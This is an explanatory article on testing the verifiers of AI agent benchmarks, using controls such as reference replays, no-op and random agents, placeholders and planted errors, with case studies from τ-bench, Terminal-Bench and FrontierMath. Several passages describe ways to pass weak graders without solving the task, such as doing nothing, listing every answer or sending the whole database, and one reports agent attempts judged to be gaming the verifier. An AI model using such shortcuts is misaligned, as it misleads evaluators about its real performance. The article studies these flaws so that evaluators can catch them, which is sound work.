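# Negative controls and corruption tests for the oracle and verifier in agent evaluation

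## What a verifier decides and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things like query databases, edit files, run programs and write to people, often over dozens of steps. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a verifier that automatically checks each attempt. The verifier is a program or, in some cases, a second language model, and a benchmark's headline score is the share of attempts it passed. Verifiers sometimes pass wrong attempts or fail correct ones, and both errors affect the score. To find these errors, evaluators test the verifier on positive controls, which are attempts they already know are correct and that it must pass, and negative controls, which they know are wrong and that it must fail. Corruption tests produce many wrong attempts by deliberately damaging correct ones.

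### From task statement to score

Take an invented task on the pattern of τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents serve the simulated customers of a shop or an airline. A customer bought two things on one order and has sent one of them, a kettle, back. The task statement tells the agent to refund the kettle's price, $80, on order A101 to the card that paid for the order, and to tell the customer the amount. The agent works inside an environment, which here consists of the shop's database, the tools that read and change it, and a language model playing the customer. The database starts like this:

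| Table | Record | Contents at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | C1 | Store credit $0 |
| Orders | A101 | Customer C1; kettle $80, toaster $40; total $120; paid with card ending 4242 |
| Orders | A102 | Customer C1; blender $80; total $80; paid with card ending 7731 |
| Refunds | none | Empty |

The second order, the second card and the store credit are there to give a careless agent something to get wrong.

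The task's writer also writes a reference solution, which here has three steps: look up the order with `get_order("A101")`, call `issue_refund(order="A101", amount=80.00, destination="card 4242")`, and send the customer the message "I have refunded $80 to your card ending in 4242." The refund call adds one row to the refunds table and changes nothing else. The reference solution is the task's oracle, the source of truth about what a correct attempt leaves behind.

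A piece of software called the harness loads the starting database, gives the agent the task statement and the tools, and lets it work until it stops. This leaves a final database and a transcript of everything the agent did and wrote. The harness then calls the verifier, which makes two checks. The state check runs the reference solution on a fresh copy of the starting database and compares the result, table by table, with the database the agent left. Any difference is a failure. The message check looks for the characters "$80" anywhere in the agent's last message to the customer. The verdict is a pass if both checks succeed and a fail otherwise. The harness repeats this process for every task, usually several times because a model's output varies from run to run, and the score is the average of the verdicts.

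Different groups use different terms. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) calls the verifier a "grader" and the final state of the environment the "outcome". It gives the example of a booking agent that writes "Your flight has been booked" in the transcript, where the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The refund verifier also checks the state, because an agent can announce a refund that it never made.

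### What the common verifiers compare

τ-bench and AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write programs to operate everyday apps, both check the final state, but in slightly different ways. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), τ-bench compares the whole final database with an annotated goal, while AppWorld runs small tests on the final state, some for task completion and some for unintended changes. Comparing the whole database catches any stray edit, but it assumes that only one final state is right. Hand-written tests can allow for several right states, but they miss any damage the test writers did not think of. To guard against both weaknesses, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ask benchmark builders to include in the oracle every state that a success could produce and to check the parts of the state that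 the task gives no reason to touch.

For coding tasks, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the output with stored expected results. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives an agent a reported bug from a public software project and accepts a patch if the tests that used to fail now pass and no other test breaks. The agent may fix the bug in its own way, because the verifier doesn't compare its patch with the reference patch. But the tests check the program's behaviour in only a few cases, so a wrong patch can pass all of them.

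Answer matching compares text with a stored answer, either as a whole or by searching for it as a fragment. Zhu and colleagues list how this can fail. Whole-string matching can reject a correct answer that uses equivalent wording or extra words. Fragment matching can accept an answer that negates the fragment (an agent that writes "I cannot refund the $80" satisfies the message check above) or one that lists every possibility. They report that the resulting errors inflate agents' measured performance by 5.2% in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks in a web browser.

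When an exact comparison is impossible, benchmarks use a language model as a judge. The model reads the transcript or the agent's output and answers questions from a rubric, such as whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. The rubric then serves as the oracle, sometimes together with a reference answer. Anthropic lists the drawbacks as cost, verdicts that vary between runs, and the need to calibrate the judge against human graders.

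One benchmark can combine several of these. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, offers five checks: the database comparison, assertions about the final state of the world (such as that a phone service is connected), plain-language assertions about the conversation, a check on what the agent communicated, and a check that every action in the reference solution occurs somewhere in the agent's run. Each task uses a subset, so a "pass" does not mean quite the same thing across the benchmark. The telecom tasks use only the assertions about the final state. The action check is much stricter than the others because it fails an agent that reaches the right result by another route. Anthropic's guide warns against demanding particular steps for this reason.

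### Two ways to be right and two to be wrong

A candidate is one attempt at a task, whether a real agent made it or an evaluator constructed it. It is correct or wrong before any verifier looks at it, which leaves four possible outcomes. Here they are with candidates for the refund task:

| | Verifier passes it | Verifier fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct candidate** | Correct accept: right refund, message says "$80" | False reject: right refund, message says "80 dollars" |
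| **Wrong candidate** | False accept: right refund, but the message promises "$800" | Correct reject: refund goes to the card ending 7731 |

Both errors in the table come from the same line of the verifier. The search for "$80" misses "80 dollars" and finds a match inside "$800".

Zhu and colleagues define outcome validity as the condition that a task is solved if and only if the verifier returns a pass. A false accept passes an unsolved task and a false reject fails a solved one, so either error violates the condition. They distinguish outcome validity from task validity, the condition that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. If the task has a shortcut, an agent can solve it without that ability, even when the verifier makes neither error.

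A verifier's error rates have different denominators, which are easy to mix up. Suppose a harness runs 100 attempts, 60 of them correct. The verifier fails 6 of the correct ones and passes 16 of the 40 wrong ones. Its false-reject rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%, and its false-accept rate is 16 out of 40, or 40%. Of the 70 attempts it passes, 16 are wrong, or about 23%. That share would change with a better or worse agent even if the verifier stayed the same.

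### Why a leaderboard does not show the errors

The leaderboard entry for those 100 attempts is 70%. An agent with 70 correct attempts and a perfect verifier would get the same entry. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from that score or from the full column of scores, and running more attempts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, the verifier's pass rate.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traces the blind spot to a habit of treating the verifier as the definition of success. If passing defines success, there is nothing to test the verifier against, however many runs use it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) shows this habit when it chooses τ-bench partly because comparing databases supplies "unambiguous success criteria". The criteria are unambiguous in that two people who run the comparison will get the same verdict,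 but that verdict can still be wrong, and a deterministic verifier will repeat the mistake each time it checks the same result.

People do find errors by reading transcripts, but what they find depends on what they choose to read. Anthropic's guide reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing the results of scientific papers. A researcher at the company then found several faults, including a verifier that rejected the answer 96.12 because the stored answer was 96.124991…. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which the model acts), the score was 95%. The guide does not separate the effect of the repairs from that of the scaffold, so the 53-point gain does not measure false rejects. In this case, a developer was investigating a disappointing result for its own model. Developers have much less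 reason to investigate flattering results, which are the kind that false accepts produce. Zhu and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that weak unit tests had left 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions on SWE-bench Verified incorrect.

Chen's audit of τ-bench is evidence against assuming that a verifier error affects all agents equally and so preserves their ranking. To build the expected state, τ-bench's reward function (its verifier) resets the live database, runs the reference solution in it and never restores the agent's version. Its first verdict is correct, and τ-bench's own runner uses only that one. But Chen's harness scored each episode again after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself. Of 4,320 recorded episodes, 4,194 had passed the database check. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded tool calls on a clean database, 2,883 passed. Overall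 success, which also depends on what the agent said, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

The correction lowered the four agents' scores by 24 to 34 points each. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first to third, although its original lead over the next agent was too small to be meaningful, and the corrected top two are not clearly separated either. The replay looks solid because it reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses character for character. Still, this is a single-author audit of a fault that appeared only when Chen's own harness interacted with a side effect in someone else's code, and he says published τ-bench scores from the official runner are unaffected. The case is instructive because the wrong scores, between 86% and 98% on customer service, looked too ordinary to make anyone check the database code.

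### The oracle problem

Software engineers met this difficulty long before there were agents to evaluate. A program that tests other programs needs some way of telling correct behaviour from incorrect, and the challenge of supplying one is the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. They define a test oracle *D* as a procedure that accepts or rejects a record of what a tester did to a system and how the system responded. Beside it they place an idealised oracle *G*, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. For any record *a*:

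- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*: it accepts nothing that is wrong, so it has no false accepts.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*: it accepts everything that is right, so it has no false rejects.

Test oracles cannot in general be both, according to Barr and colleagues, and *G* is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases.

Papers on agents use the word "oracle" in two ways. In software testing, it means the procedure that accepts or rejects, which is the verifier, and Chen uses it in this sense. It can also mean, as it does here, the source of truth that the verifier consults, such as a reference solution or a stored answer. The distinction matters because the verifier and the source of truth can fail separately. If the reference solution for the refund task mistakenly listed card 7731 instead of 4242, the state check would work correctly but fail every agent that refunded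 the right card.

A stored oracle records what a person or program took to be the right answer, so it can also differ from *G*. Agents sometimes find solutions that the record doesn't cover. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the result better for the customer than the expected one, but an airline might well disagree. Someone has to decide what the task required before that verdict can be counted as a false reject.

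### Controls

Laboratories face a similar problem. They cannot know the true content of the samples they analyse, so they also run a few samples whose content they do know. A laboratory testing blood for a virus will include one sample that certainly contains the virus and one tube of clean water. If the water tests positive, something is wrong with the procedure, whatever the patients' results look like. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, carried the idea into epidemiology, where researchers observe people instead of experimenting on them and hidden differences between groups can look like the effect of a drug. One example of a negative control there is an illness that the drug cannot cause. If the drug seems to cause it anyway, the study is biased. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates the idea as two conditions.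 A valid negative control has no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and it is open to the same biases as the relation that the researchers care about. The second condition is harder to meet. For verifiers, it means that a wrong candidate should contain the kind of mistake real agents make, because a candidate that is merely wrong may fail for unrelated reasons. An empty database in the refund task would fail the state check at once, and the evaluator would learn very little about whether the verifier can tell $80 from $800.

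## Checking the reference solution

If a task ships with a reference solution, evaluators can use it as a positive control. Before running any agents, they can run the solution as if an agent had produced it and check that the verifier passes it, since a failure means something is broken.

### How to replay a reference

For the refund task, a replay goes like this:

1. Load a fresh copy of the starting database. A refund left over from an earlier run could change the verdict.
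2. Carry out the three steps of the reference solution with the agent's own tools.
3. Let the harness grade the result exactly as it grades an agent's attempt.
4. Start again from a fresh database several times and compare the verdicts.

Calling the verifier directly would be quicker but would leave the harness untested. A harness can copy the wrong folder, stop the tests too early or misread their output, and any of these faults would fail correct agents too.

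The repeats are meant to catch verdicts that depend on chance. Suppose the shop's database stamps each refund with the time, to the minute, and the state check compares the stamps. The reference passes if the replay and the verifier's own run of the reference fall in the same minute, and fails otherwise. A few repeats can easily miss this kind of fault. If a verdict flips one time in ten, there is only a 27% chance that the verdicts from three runs will differ.

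Benchmark builders can replay their reference solutions before release and repair any that fail. Rana and Ivanov (2026) did this in *Anchor* for ERP-Bench, their benchmark of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a program companies use to manage orders, stock and production. All 300 reference solutions earned full reward, while an agent that did nothing earned zero on every task. Full reward is a demanding standard because the verifier makes an average of about 56 checks on an easy task and 123 on a hard one.

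The result is largely due to how they built the tasks. Rana and Ivanov think benchmarks go wrong when people write the instruction, the environment, the reference solution and the verifier separately, so that the four end up describing slightly different tasks, a problem they call artifact drift. In their method, an expert describes a business process, and an engineer turns the description into a constraint program, which lists the decisions to make, the rules to obey and the quantity to minimise (usually spending). A solver finds a solution and proves that no better one exists under those rules. Software then generates all four pieces from the solved program. When a replay fails, the engineer can fix the program or the code that translates it and regenerate every affected task. The perfect result therefore applies to the benchmark after any such repairs.

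### When the reference fails

Outsiders who replay someone else's reference solutions can get much worse results. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, studied software that writes verifiers automatically. To compare its verdicts with those of official verifiers, they first had to find out which official verdicts they could trust. One of their benchmarks was Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work at a computer's command line and the verifier runs tests on the files they leave behind. Out of 66 reference scripts, 22 failed their tests and 10 more produced no verdict. One further environment did not build.

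| Benchmark | References replayed | Full marks | Who ran the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP-Bench | 300 | 300 | Rana and Ivanov, who built the benchmark |
| SWE-bench Verified (a selection) | 140 | 140 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 106 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 40 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 33 | Zhang and colleagues |

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, four reference solutions scored below full marks, and the verdicts on three others changed over three runs. On SWE-bench Verified, every reference solution passed all three times, but Zhang and colleagues still dropped two tasks because the verifier's verdict on a wrong patch changed between runs.

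Zhang and colleagues excluded the 33 lost Terminal-Bench tasks as staging failures, meaning failures of their own environment, rather than reporting them as defects in Terminal-Bench. They did so because a replay can fail when the reference is wrong, when the verifier is wrong, or when the auditor's setup differs from the one the task was written for. For example, a script may download a package that has since changed, or need more memory or time than the auditor's machine allows. The same script might pass on the maintainers' machines. They count a defect only when they can demonstrate it by running a candidate. If the reference fails, a damaged copy of it will probably fail too, so the auditor can't learn whether the tests detect the damage. In their audit of another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, they ran counterexamples for 70 suspected defects, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference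 had not earned full marks.

This seems right for an audit that publishes accusations, but it doesn't establish the cause of each failure. Some of the 33 may well be real defects. An auditor can narrow down the cause by replaying the reference solution on the maintainers' published software image and recommended hardware. If it passes there, the auditor's setup caused the original failure. Otherwise, the benchmark is probably at fault.

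For someone who only wants to score agents, the problem is the same no matter who is to blame. In the environment that Zhang and colleagues used, an agent that reproduced the reference solution on all 66 tasks would have scored 50%. Websites also move and software packages are updated, so a reference that passed when a benchmark was released can fail a year later. It makes sense to replay the references before each round of evaluation, on the machines that will run the agents.

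### When the reference and the verifier are both wrong

A passed replay shows that the reference and the verifier agree. They can agree on a mistake.

Replaying the earlier refund reference, which lists card 7731 by mistake, won't reveal the error, because the state check builds its expected database from the same reference. The replay compares the reference with itself, so it always passes. In the notation of Barr and colleagues, it establishes *D(r)*, that the verifier accepts the reference *r*, but the evaluator wants to know *G(r)*, whether the reference is right.

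With this kind of verifier, a replay can reveal a crash, an unstable verdict or a fault in the message check, but never a wrong refund. If the verifier uses separately written tests, a clerical error in the reference will usually make the replay fail. But the same person often writes both the reference and the tests, and someone who has misread the shop's refund policy will make the same mistake in both.

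Anchor's method is especially prone to this weakness. Because it generates everything from one program, the pieces have few opportunities to disagree, and their agreement is only weak evidence that the program is right. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that the program can leave out a business rule, in which case the instruction, reference and verifier will all leave it out too. They also had a language model compare the program and the four things generated from it and flag inconsistencies. This can find a bad translation, but a rule missing from all five creates no inconsistency to flag.

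### Getting a second opinion

The most direct remedy is to have a second writer solve the refund task from its statement, database and tools, without looking at the reference. The evaluator runs both solutions and compares the final databases. One shows a refund to card 4242 and the other to card 7731, so somebody has to check the order to see which is right.

Comparing two writers' solutions works best when the writers are independent. If each gets 10% of tasks wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1%, and even then their solutions will often disagree because the mistakes differ. An ambiguous task statement can mislead both writers in the same way, which makes shared mistakes more common than this estimate.

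An expert who has done the job can also review the reference directly and notice a missing business rule, which no replay will reveal. Ten freelancers with at least five years' experience of systems like Odoo helped Rana and Ivanov, spending about 20 hours in interviews about how the work is done and another 20 reviewing early versions of the tasks. That review time was short, at about 40 minutes for each of the 29 workflow patterns behind the 300 tasks.

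Agents can expose a wrong reference if the task asks for the best solution and not just an acceptable one. Suppose the constraint program leaves out a cheap supplier listed in Odoo. The solver will certify an unnecessarily expensive plan as optimal, and an agent that finds the cheap supplier will beat it. Rana and Ivanov checked all 16,159 of their agent runs for any that obeyed every constraint and still did better than the certified solution, and found none.

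The number is less reassuring than it sounds. An agent can only beat the optimum in a run that obeys the constraints, and agents obeyed them in 25.9% of the 15,000 runs for which Rana and Ivanov report the figure, or about 3,900. Another 24 of the 300 tasks have no quantity to minimise, so there is no optimum to beat. The scan can detect a program that is stricter than the verifier, but not one that is too lax in the same way as the verifier. If both omit a rule that purchases over a certain amount need a manager's approval, agents that break the rule still won't beat the optimum, because the solver computed it without the rule.

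### Tasks that no agent solves

Another warning sign that is easy to spot is a task that every agent fails. The task may be very hard, its reference solution may be wrong, or its environment may be missing something. Broken tasks can make up a large share of the unsolved ones even when a benchmark has few of them overall. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, for example, 5 might be broken so that no agent can pass them, and 10 might be sound but too hard for current agents. A third of the 15 unsolved tasks would then be broken. If better agents later solved 8 of the 10 hard tasks, 5 of the 7 remaining unsolved tasks would be broken.

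Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* shows how much work it takes to separate difficult tasks from broken ones. The Terminal-Bench team wanted a small collection of tasks that are hard for good reasons, and started from 6,627 tasks in 54 benchmarks. They kept the 1,311 that leading models solved in at most 6 of 18 attempts, using three model families, two agent programs per family and three attempts per combination. Gemini 3 Flash then audited each task, with access to the instructions, tests, reference solution and recorded attempts. It checked for tests of requirements missing from the instructions, and for difficulty that came from trivia such as decimal places. This left 307 tasks for 14 human reviewers, who rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

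The causes varied. In GAIA2, a helper program never triggered the simulated events that the tasks depended on, so every attempt ran out of time. In SkillsBench, the verifier used stored spreadsheet values that were out of date, so it failed correct answers until the team made it recalculate them. The team also found tests in SWE-bench Pro that rejected valid solutions. Adapters had converted all these benchmarks to a common format and could have introduced some of the faults.

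To check Gemini, the automated auditor, the Terminal-Bench team had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, repeat the audit on 74 tasks. The two models agreed on 89% of their decisions to accept, reject or call a task unsure. Gemini was stricter and never accepted a task that Opus rejected. This agreement doesn't show that Gemini is a reliable auditor, because two models can overlook the same problems. Human reviewers saw only tasks that Gemini had let through, and they still found many of them broken.

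After the human round, a panel of three chose 100 tasks, and the team repaired or dropped the faulty ones, leaving 82. A model judge then reviewed 1,414 attempts at these tasks. It classified 9 as gaming the verifier and 39 as wrongful failures caused by faults in the verifier or the infrastructure. The team reports that about 97% of the verdicts hold up, but most of those are undisputed failures. Only 134 attempts passed legitimately, so if the 39 all deserved to pass, the system failed 39 of 173 successful attempts, or about 23%.

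A search for unsolved tasks also misses a wrong reference solution that matches a common mistake, because agents that make the mistake will pass and nobody will review the task.

### The FrontierMath correction

The biggest recent correction of a benchmark's stored answers was to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains with funding from OpenAI. A model can run Python code while it works, and then submits a short program that returns its answer. Most of the problems are in Tiers 1–3, and a smaller set of research-level problems makes up Tier 4.

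According to Epoch AI, expert mathematicians checked each FrontierMath problem for correctness and ambiguity, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimates an error rate of 7% for the original release, counting fatally ambiguous statements and faults in the answer key or the script that checks answers. Epoch expected the rate to fall as it fixed the errors it found.

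Some errors in reference solutions came to light when models answered correctly. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models. Two versions of the model should have received credit for both problems, and three other models or versions should have received credit for one. A model's answer serves as a kind of second derivation, which evaluators get from every evaluation without extra work. When several models give the same answer and it differs from the stored one, the stored one is worth checking, although models can share a misconception.

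The full extent of the problem emerged only when Epoch went through the whole benchmark with the help of AI. In a notice of 11 May 2026 on the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. The corrected version followed on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these counts, from which the original sizes follow by addition:

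| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems (42%). That is more than the one-third flagged in May, so either the human reviewers found errors the first pass had missed or the AI-assisted search continued after the notice.

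Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". It reports that scores rose across the board on the new version, while the models' ranking stayed similar. We would expect a general rise if the old errors mostly caused correct answers to fail. Because the ranking changed little, the errors misled people who used FrontierMath to compare models much less than people who used it to judge how good the models were at mathematics. Epoch both built the benchmark and decided which of its problems were wrong, but it had little to gain from announcing an error rate several times its earlier estimate.

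A benchmark can avoid wrong stored answers by not storing any. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Models have to prove or disprove each statement, so no answer key is needed. The remaining risk is that someone misstates a problem in Lean, in which case a model can produce a valid proof that doesn't settle the original problem.

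### Planting errors to test the reviewers

FrontierMath's history gives a rough idea of how much expert review can miss. If 42% of the problems in the early sample had errors and the second reviewers found errors in 5%, they caught about one faulty problem in eight. The real figure could be quite different, because the benchmark has grown since then and the reviewers may have been using a narrower definition of an error. Even a rough estimate would have been useful at the time, though. Evaluators can get one through what software engineers call error seeding, in which they put known errors into the material before the review and count how many the reviewers find.

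Suppose an evaluator has a benchmark of 200 tasks, picks 20 whose references have already passed careful checking, and adds to each one an error that a tired writer might make. In the refund task, this could mean changing the card to 7731 or refunding the price of the toaster. Reviewers then check all 200 tasks without knowing which ones were altered. If they find 12 of the 20 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%. Say they also find 9 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those 9 are about 60% of the total, so the benchmark contained about 9/0.6 = 15 real errors, about 6 of which the reviewers missed.

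With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%, which implies between 11 and 25 real errors. The evaluator should also count false alarms on sound tasks, since a reviewer who flags everything would find every planted error.

The planted errors have to be hard enough to find that they test the reviewers. Any reviewer would notice a refund to an order that doesn't exist, so planting one would make the reviewers look better than they are. Each damaged task should also still pass a replay. This happens automatically with the refund verifier, because the expected database changes along with the reference. If the tests were written separately, the evaluator has to change them to match, or the replay will catch the error before any reviewer sees it. The evaluator has to restore the original references afterwards,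 so they should keep a list of the damaged tasks.

Zhang and colleagues ran a very small test of this kind, with verifiers instead of stored answers, on the language model that helped with their audit. They gave the model one verifier that they had written to be correct and one with a planted defect. The model reported no problem in the correct verifier and found the defect in the other. This rules out an auditor that flags everything or nothing, but an auditor that misses half of all defects would have an even chance of finding this one.

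## Runs that ought to fail

Replaying reference solutions cannot detect a verifier that passes every run, so evaluators also test it with negative controls, which are runs that should fail. These range from an agent that does nothing to one that does everything correctly except make the refund it reports. Controls that more closely resemble a correct run can expose more faults, but they take more work to build and are easier to get wrong.

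### Doing nothing

For a no-op run, the evaluator replaces the agent with a program that stops immediately, without calling a tool or sending a message, and lets the harness grade the result. In the refund task, the refunds table is still empty and there is no message to search, so both checks fail.

A no-op run that passes usually means the starting environment already satisfies the verifier. The tests may check only conditions that were true from the start, or an earlier run's solution may still be in place. A pass can also mean that the verifier crashed and the harness recorded the crash as a pass.

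Rana and Ivanov use a no-op run to find verifiers that are too lax, complementing the replay, which finds ones that are too strict. Their no-op run scored zero on all 300 ERP-Bench tasks, even though the verifier gives partial credit. A quarter of the reward is for obeying the task's constraints, and an agent that breaks one constraint can still get part of that quarter for obeying the others. An agent that orders nothing hasn't bought from a forbidden supplier or used more stock than there is, so it could easily have received some of this credit. It probably scored zero because the verifier also sets the whole reward to zero for certain structural violations. A benchmark with partial credit and no such rule may well reward agents for doing nothing.

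Official verifiers for command-line tasks also do well on this control. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the 72 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science that they had kept after replaying the references, and the official tests failed the no-op every time. Verifiers written by language models are less dependable. Zhang and colleagues had seven off-the-shelf agent programs, all running the same model, write verifiers for 33 of the Terminal-Bench tasks. These verifiers rejected the no-op on between 64% and 94% of tasks, depending on the program, while those from Veritas, Zhang and colleagues' own system, rejected it on 97%. A missing verdict counted as an error, so part of the gap comes from verifiers that never ran. But each program had already had some help, because the pipeline tried every new verifier on a candidate known to be wrong, such as the untouched environment, and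 asked for one rewrite if the candidate passed.

### When doing nothing is the right outcome

The best-known failure of this control is on τ-bench. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model when τ-bench came out, had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

The code that compares the databases was working as intended. τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The expected final database for such a task is the same as the starting database, so an agent that does nothing matches it.

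The airline score can't distinguish an agent that understood the rules from one that stopped working. That doesn't mean every agent's score was 38 points too high. A real agent may have looked up the ticket, read the airline's rules and refused for the right reason. The GPT-4o agent must also have failed at least a few of the tasks that the idle agent passed, since it passed fewer tasks overall.

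The idle agent's pass is a false accept if the task required answering the customer as well as leaving the ticket alone. If leaving the ticket alone was the only requirement, the pass is correct, but the task measures very little. Zhu and colleagues treat the case as a failure of both task validity and outcome validity.

More than a year later, Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in τ²-Bench. They ran a no-op on 146 airline and banking tasks. On 24 of them, all from the airline set, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so the no-op passed the database comparison. τ²-Bench could still have caught it by checking the agent's tool calls or searching its messages for required information, but none of these tasks counts tool calls towards the reward, and 23 of the 24 have no required information. The no-op got full marks on those 23.

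A verifier *V* that checks only the final state can't distinguish a correct refusal from a no-op run. Both end in the starting state *s₀*, so both get the verdict *V(s₀)*. If that is a pass, the verifier accepts an agent that did nothing, and if it is a fail, it rejects an agent that was right to refuse. Checking the database more thoroughly wouldn't separate the two runs, so the verifier needs evidence beyond the final state, or the task has to change so that the runs end in different states.

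Here is a version for the shop. The customer asks for the price of the toaster, which they have kept, and the shop only refunds goods that customers have sent back. The reference solution looks up the order and sends the message "I can't refund the toaster until you return it." There are several ways to repair the verifier:

- **Check the message.** The verifier can require the agent to tell the customer that the toaster has to come back first. The no-op then fails. An agent that sends the same refusal to every customer would still pass, so the evaluator should add that agent as another negative control.
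- **Check the transcript.** The verifier can require the agent to have looked up the order before refusing. This is safe only for steps that no correct run could skip, and it can't show that the agent took any notice of what it read.
- **Make the refusal leave a record.** If the shop's policy tells agents to log each declined request with a reason, the reference solution adds a row to the database and the state check works again. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, uses a related design in which the agent has to write something that depends on a condition, so that a slip in its reasoning shows up in the database.
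- **Pair the task with its opposite.** *AgentAbstain* (2026) matches tasks in which the agent should act with variants in which it should abstain. The shop's pair would be two customers, one who kept the toaster and one who returned it.

Pairing works best against fixed habits if the agent gets credit only for handling both cases correctly. An agent that never acts fails one case in every pair, and so does an agent that always pays. An agent that decides by tossing a coin gets both cases right a quarter of the time. Pairing doesn't check whether the agent answered the customer who kept the toaster, so the message check is still needed.

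### Empty and random answers

For tasks that end with an answer rather than a change to the environment, the simplest wrong answer is an empty one. It exposes verifiers that treat a missing answer as a match. Zhu and colleagues found this flaw in WebArena, where the correct answer to some tasks is "N/A" and the model judge accepts an empty reply. Checks written in ordinary code can have the same flaw. In most programming languages, every string contains the empty string, so if the writer of the refund task forgot to fill in the expected text "$80", the message check would pass any message, including an empty one.

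Random answers show how often an agent could pass by guessing. In the refund task, a guessing agent could pick one of the two orders, one of the three amounts in the database ($40, $80 or $120) and one of three destinations (either of the two cards, or store credit), and tell the customer the amount it picked. One of these 18 combinations is right, so a guess passes about 6% of the time. If the verifier checked only the amount, a guess would pass a third of the time.

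So random runs should pass at the rate expected from guessing, which isn't always zero. One random run is not much use for measuring that rate. In a task this small, the evaluator can instead try all 18 combinations and confirm that exactly one passes. Larger tasks need many random runs, and tasks with yes-or-no answers will never do well on this control, however good the verifier is.

An agent can also pass a check by giving every possible answer at once. A message that mentions $40, $80 and $120 passes the message check for the refund, although the state check still fails the run if the agent issued no refund. On τ-bench, 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks check for text copied directly from the database. According to Zhu and colleagues, an agent that sends the customer the entire database passes these tasks. This raises the score an agent can get on the airline tasks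 without understanding them to 40%.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders publish the scores of such trivial agents next to the scores of real ones. SWE-Lancer, BIRD and Cybench, which were among the benchmarks they assessed, had not done so. Reporting these scores takes little effort, and a reader who sees 35% for GPT-4o next to 38% for an agent that does nothing will know to be careful.

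### Placeholders

Many coding tasks come with an unfinished file that the agent is supposed to replace. If the agent leaves it alone, the file still has the right name, runs without errors and returns the right kind of value. Submitting it unchanged is therefore a stronger control than submitting an empty file, and it exposes verifiers that check an answer's form but not its correctness.

A Terminal-Bench-Science task about finding damage in a metal plate shows the difference. Twelve sensors in a ring on the plate take turns sending an ultrasonic wave, which the others record. Damage changes the signals that pass near it. The agent receives recordings from a healthy plate and must write a function that takes a new set of recordings and returns the position of the damage. The official tests run the function on seven damaged plates and require an error of at most 2 cm on every one. The placeholder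 that comes with the task returns the centre of the plate for any input. The official tests include a negative control for this placeholder, and they reject it.

Zhang and colleagues compared the official tests with two verifiers that agents had written for the task. OpenCode, one of the seven off-the-shelf programs, wrote one verifier. Veritas, which is OpenCode with extra instructions about writing verifiers, wrote the other.

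| Candidate | Official tests | OpenCode's verifier | Veritas's verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Placeholder left in place | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Solution file emptied | Fail | Fail | Fail |

OpenCode's verifier ran the function only on recordings of the healthy plate. A healthy plate has no damage to find, so the verifier could only check that the function returned a position on the plate, and the placeholder passes by returning the centre. Veritas's verifier altered the healthy signals to imitate damage at three known points and required an error of at most 3 cm. All three points are 5.7 cm from the centre, so the placeholder fails.

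An evaluator who tested OpenCode's verifier only with the reference solution and an empty file would have found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues picked this task to illustrate an advantage of their own system, so it doesn't show how often the two verifiers differ. But two more of the seven programs wrote verifiers that accepted the placeholder.

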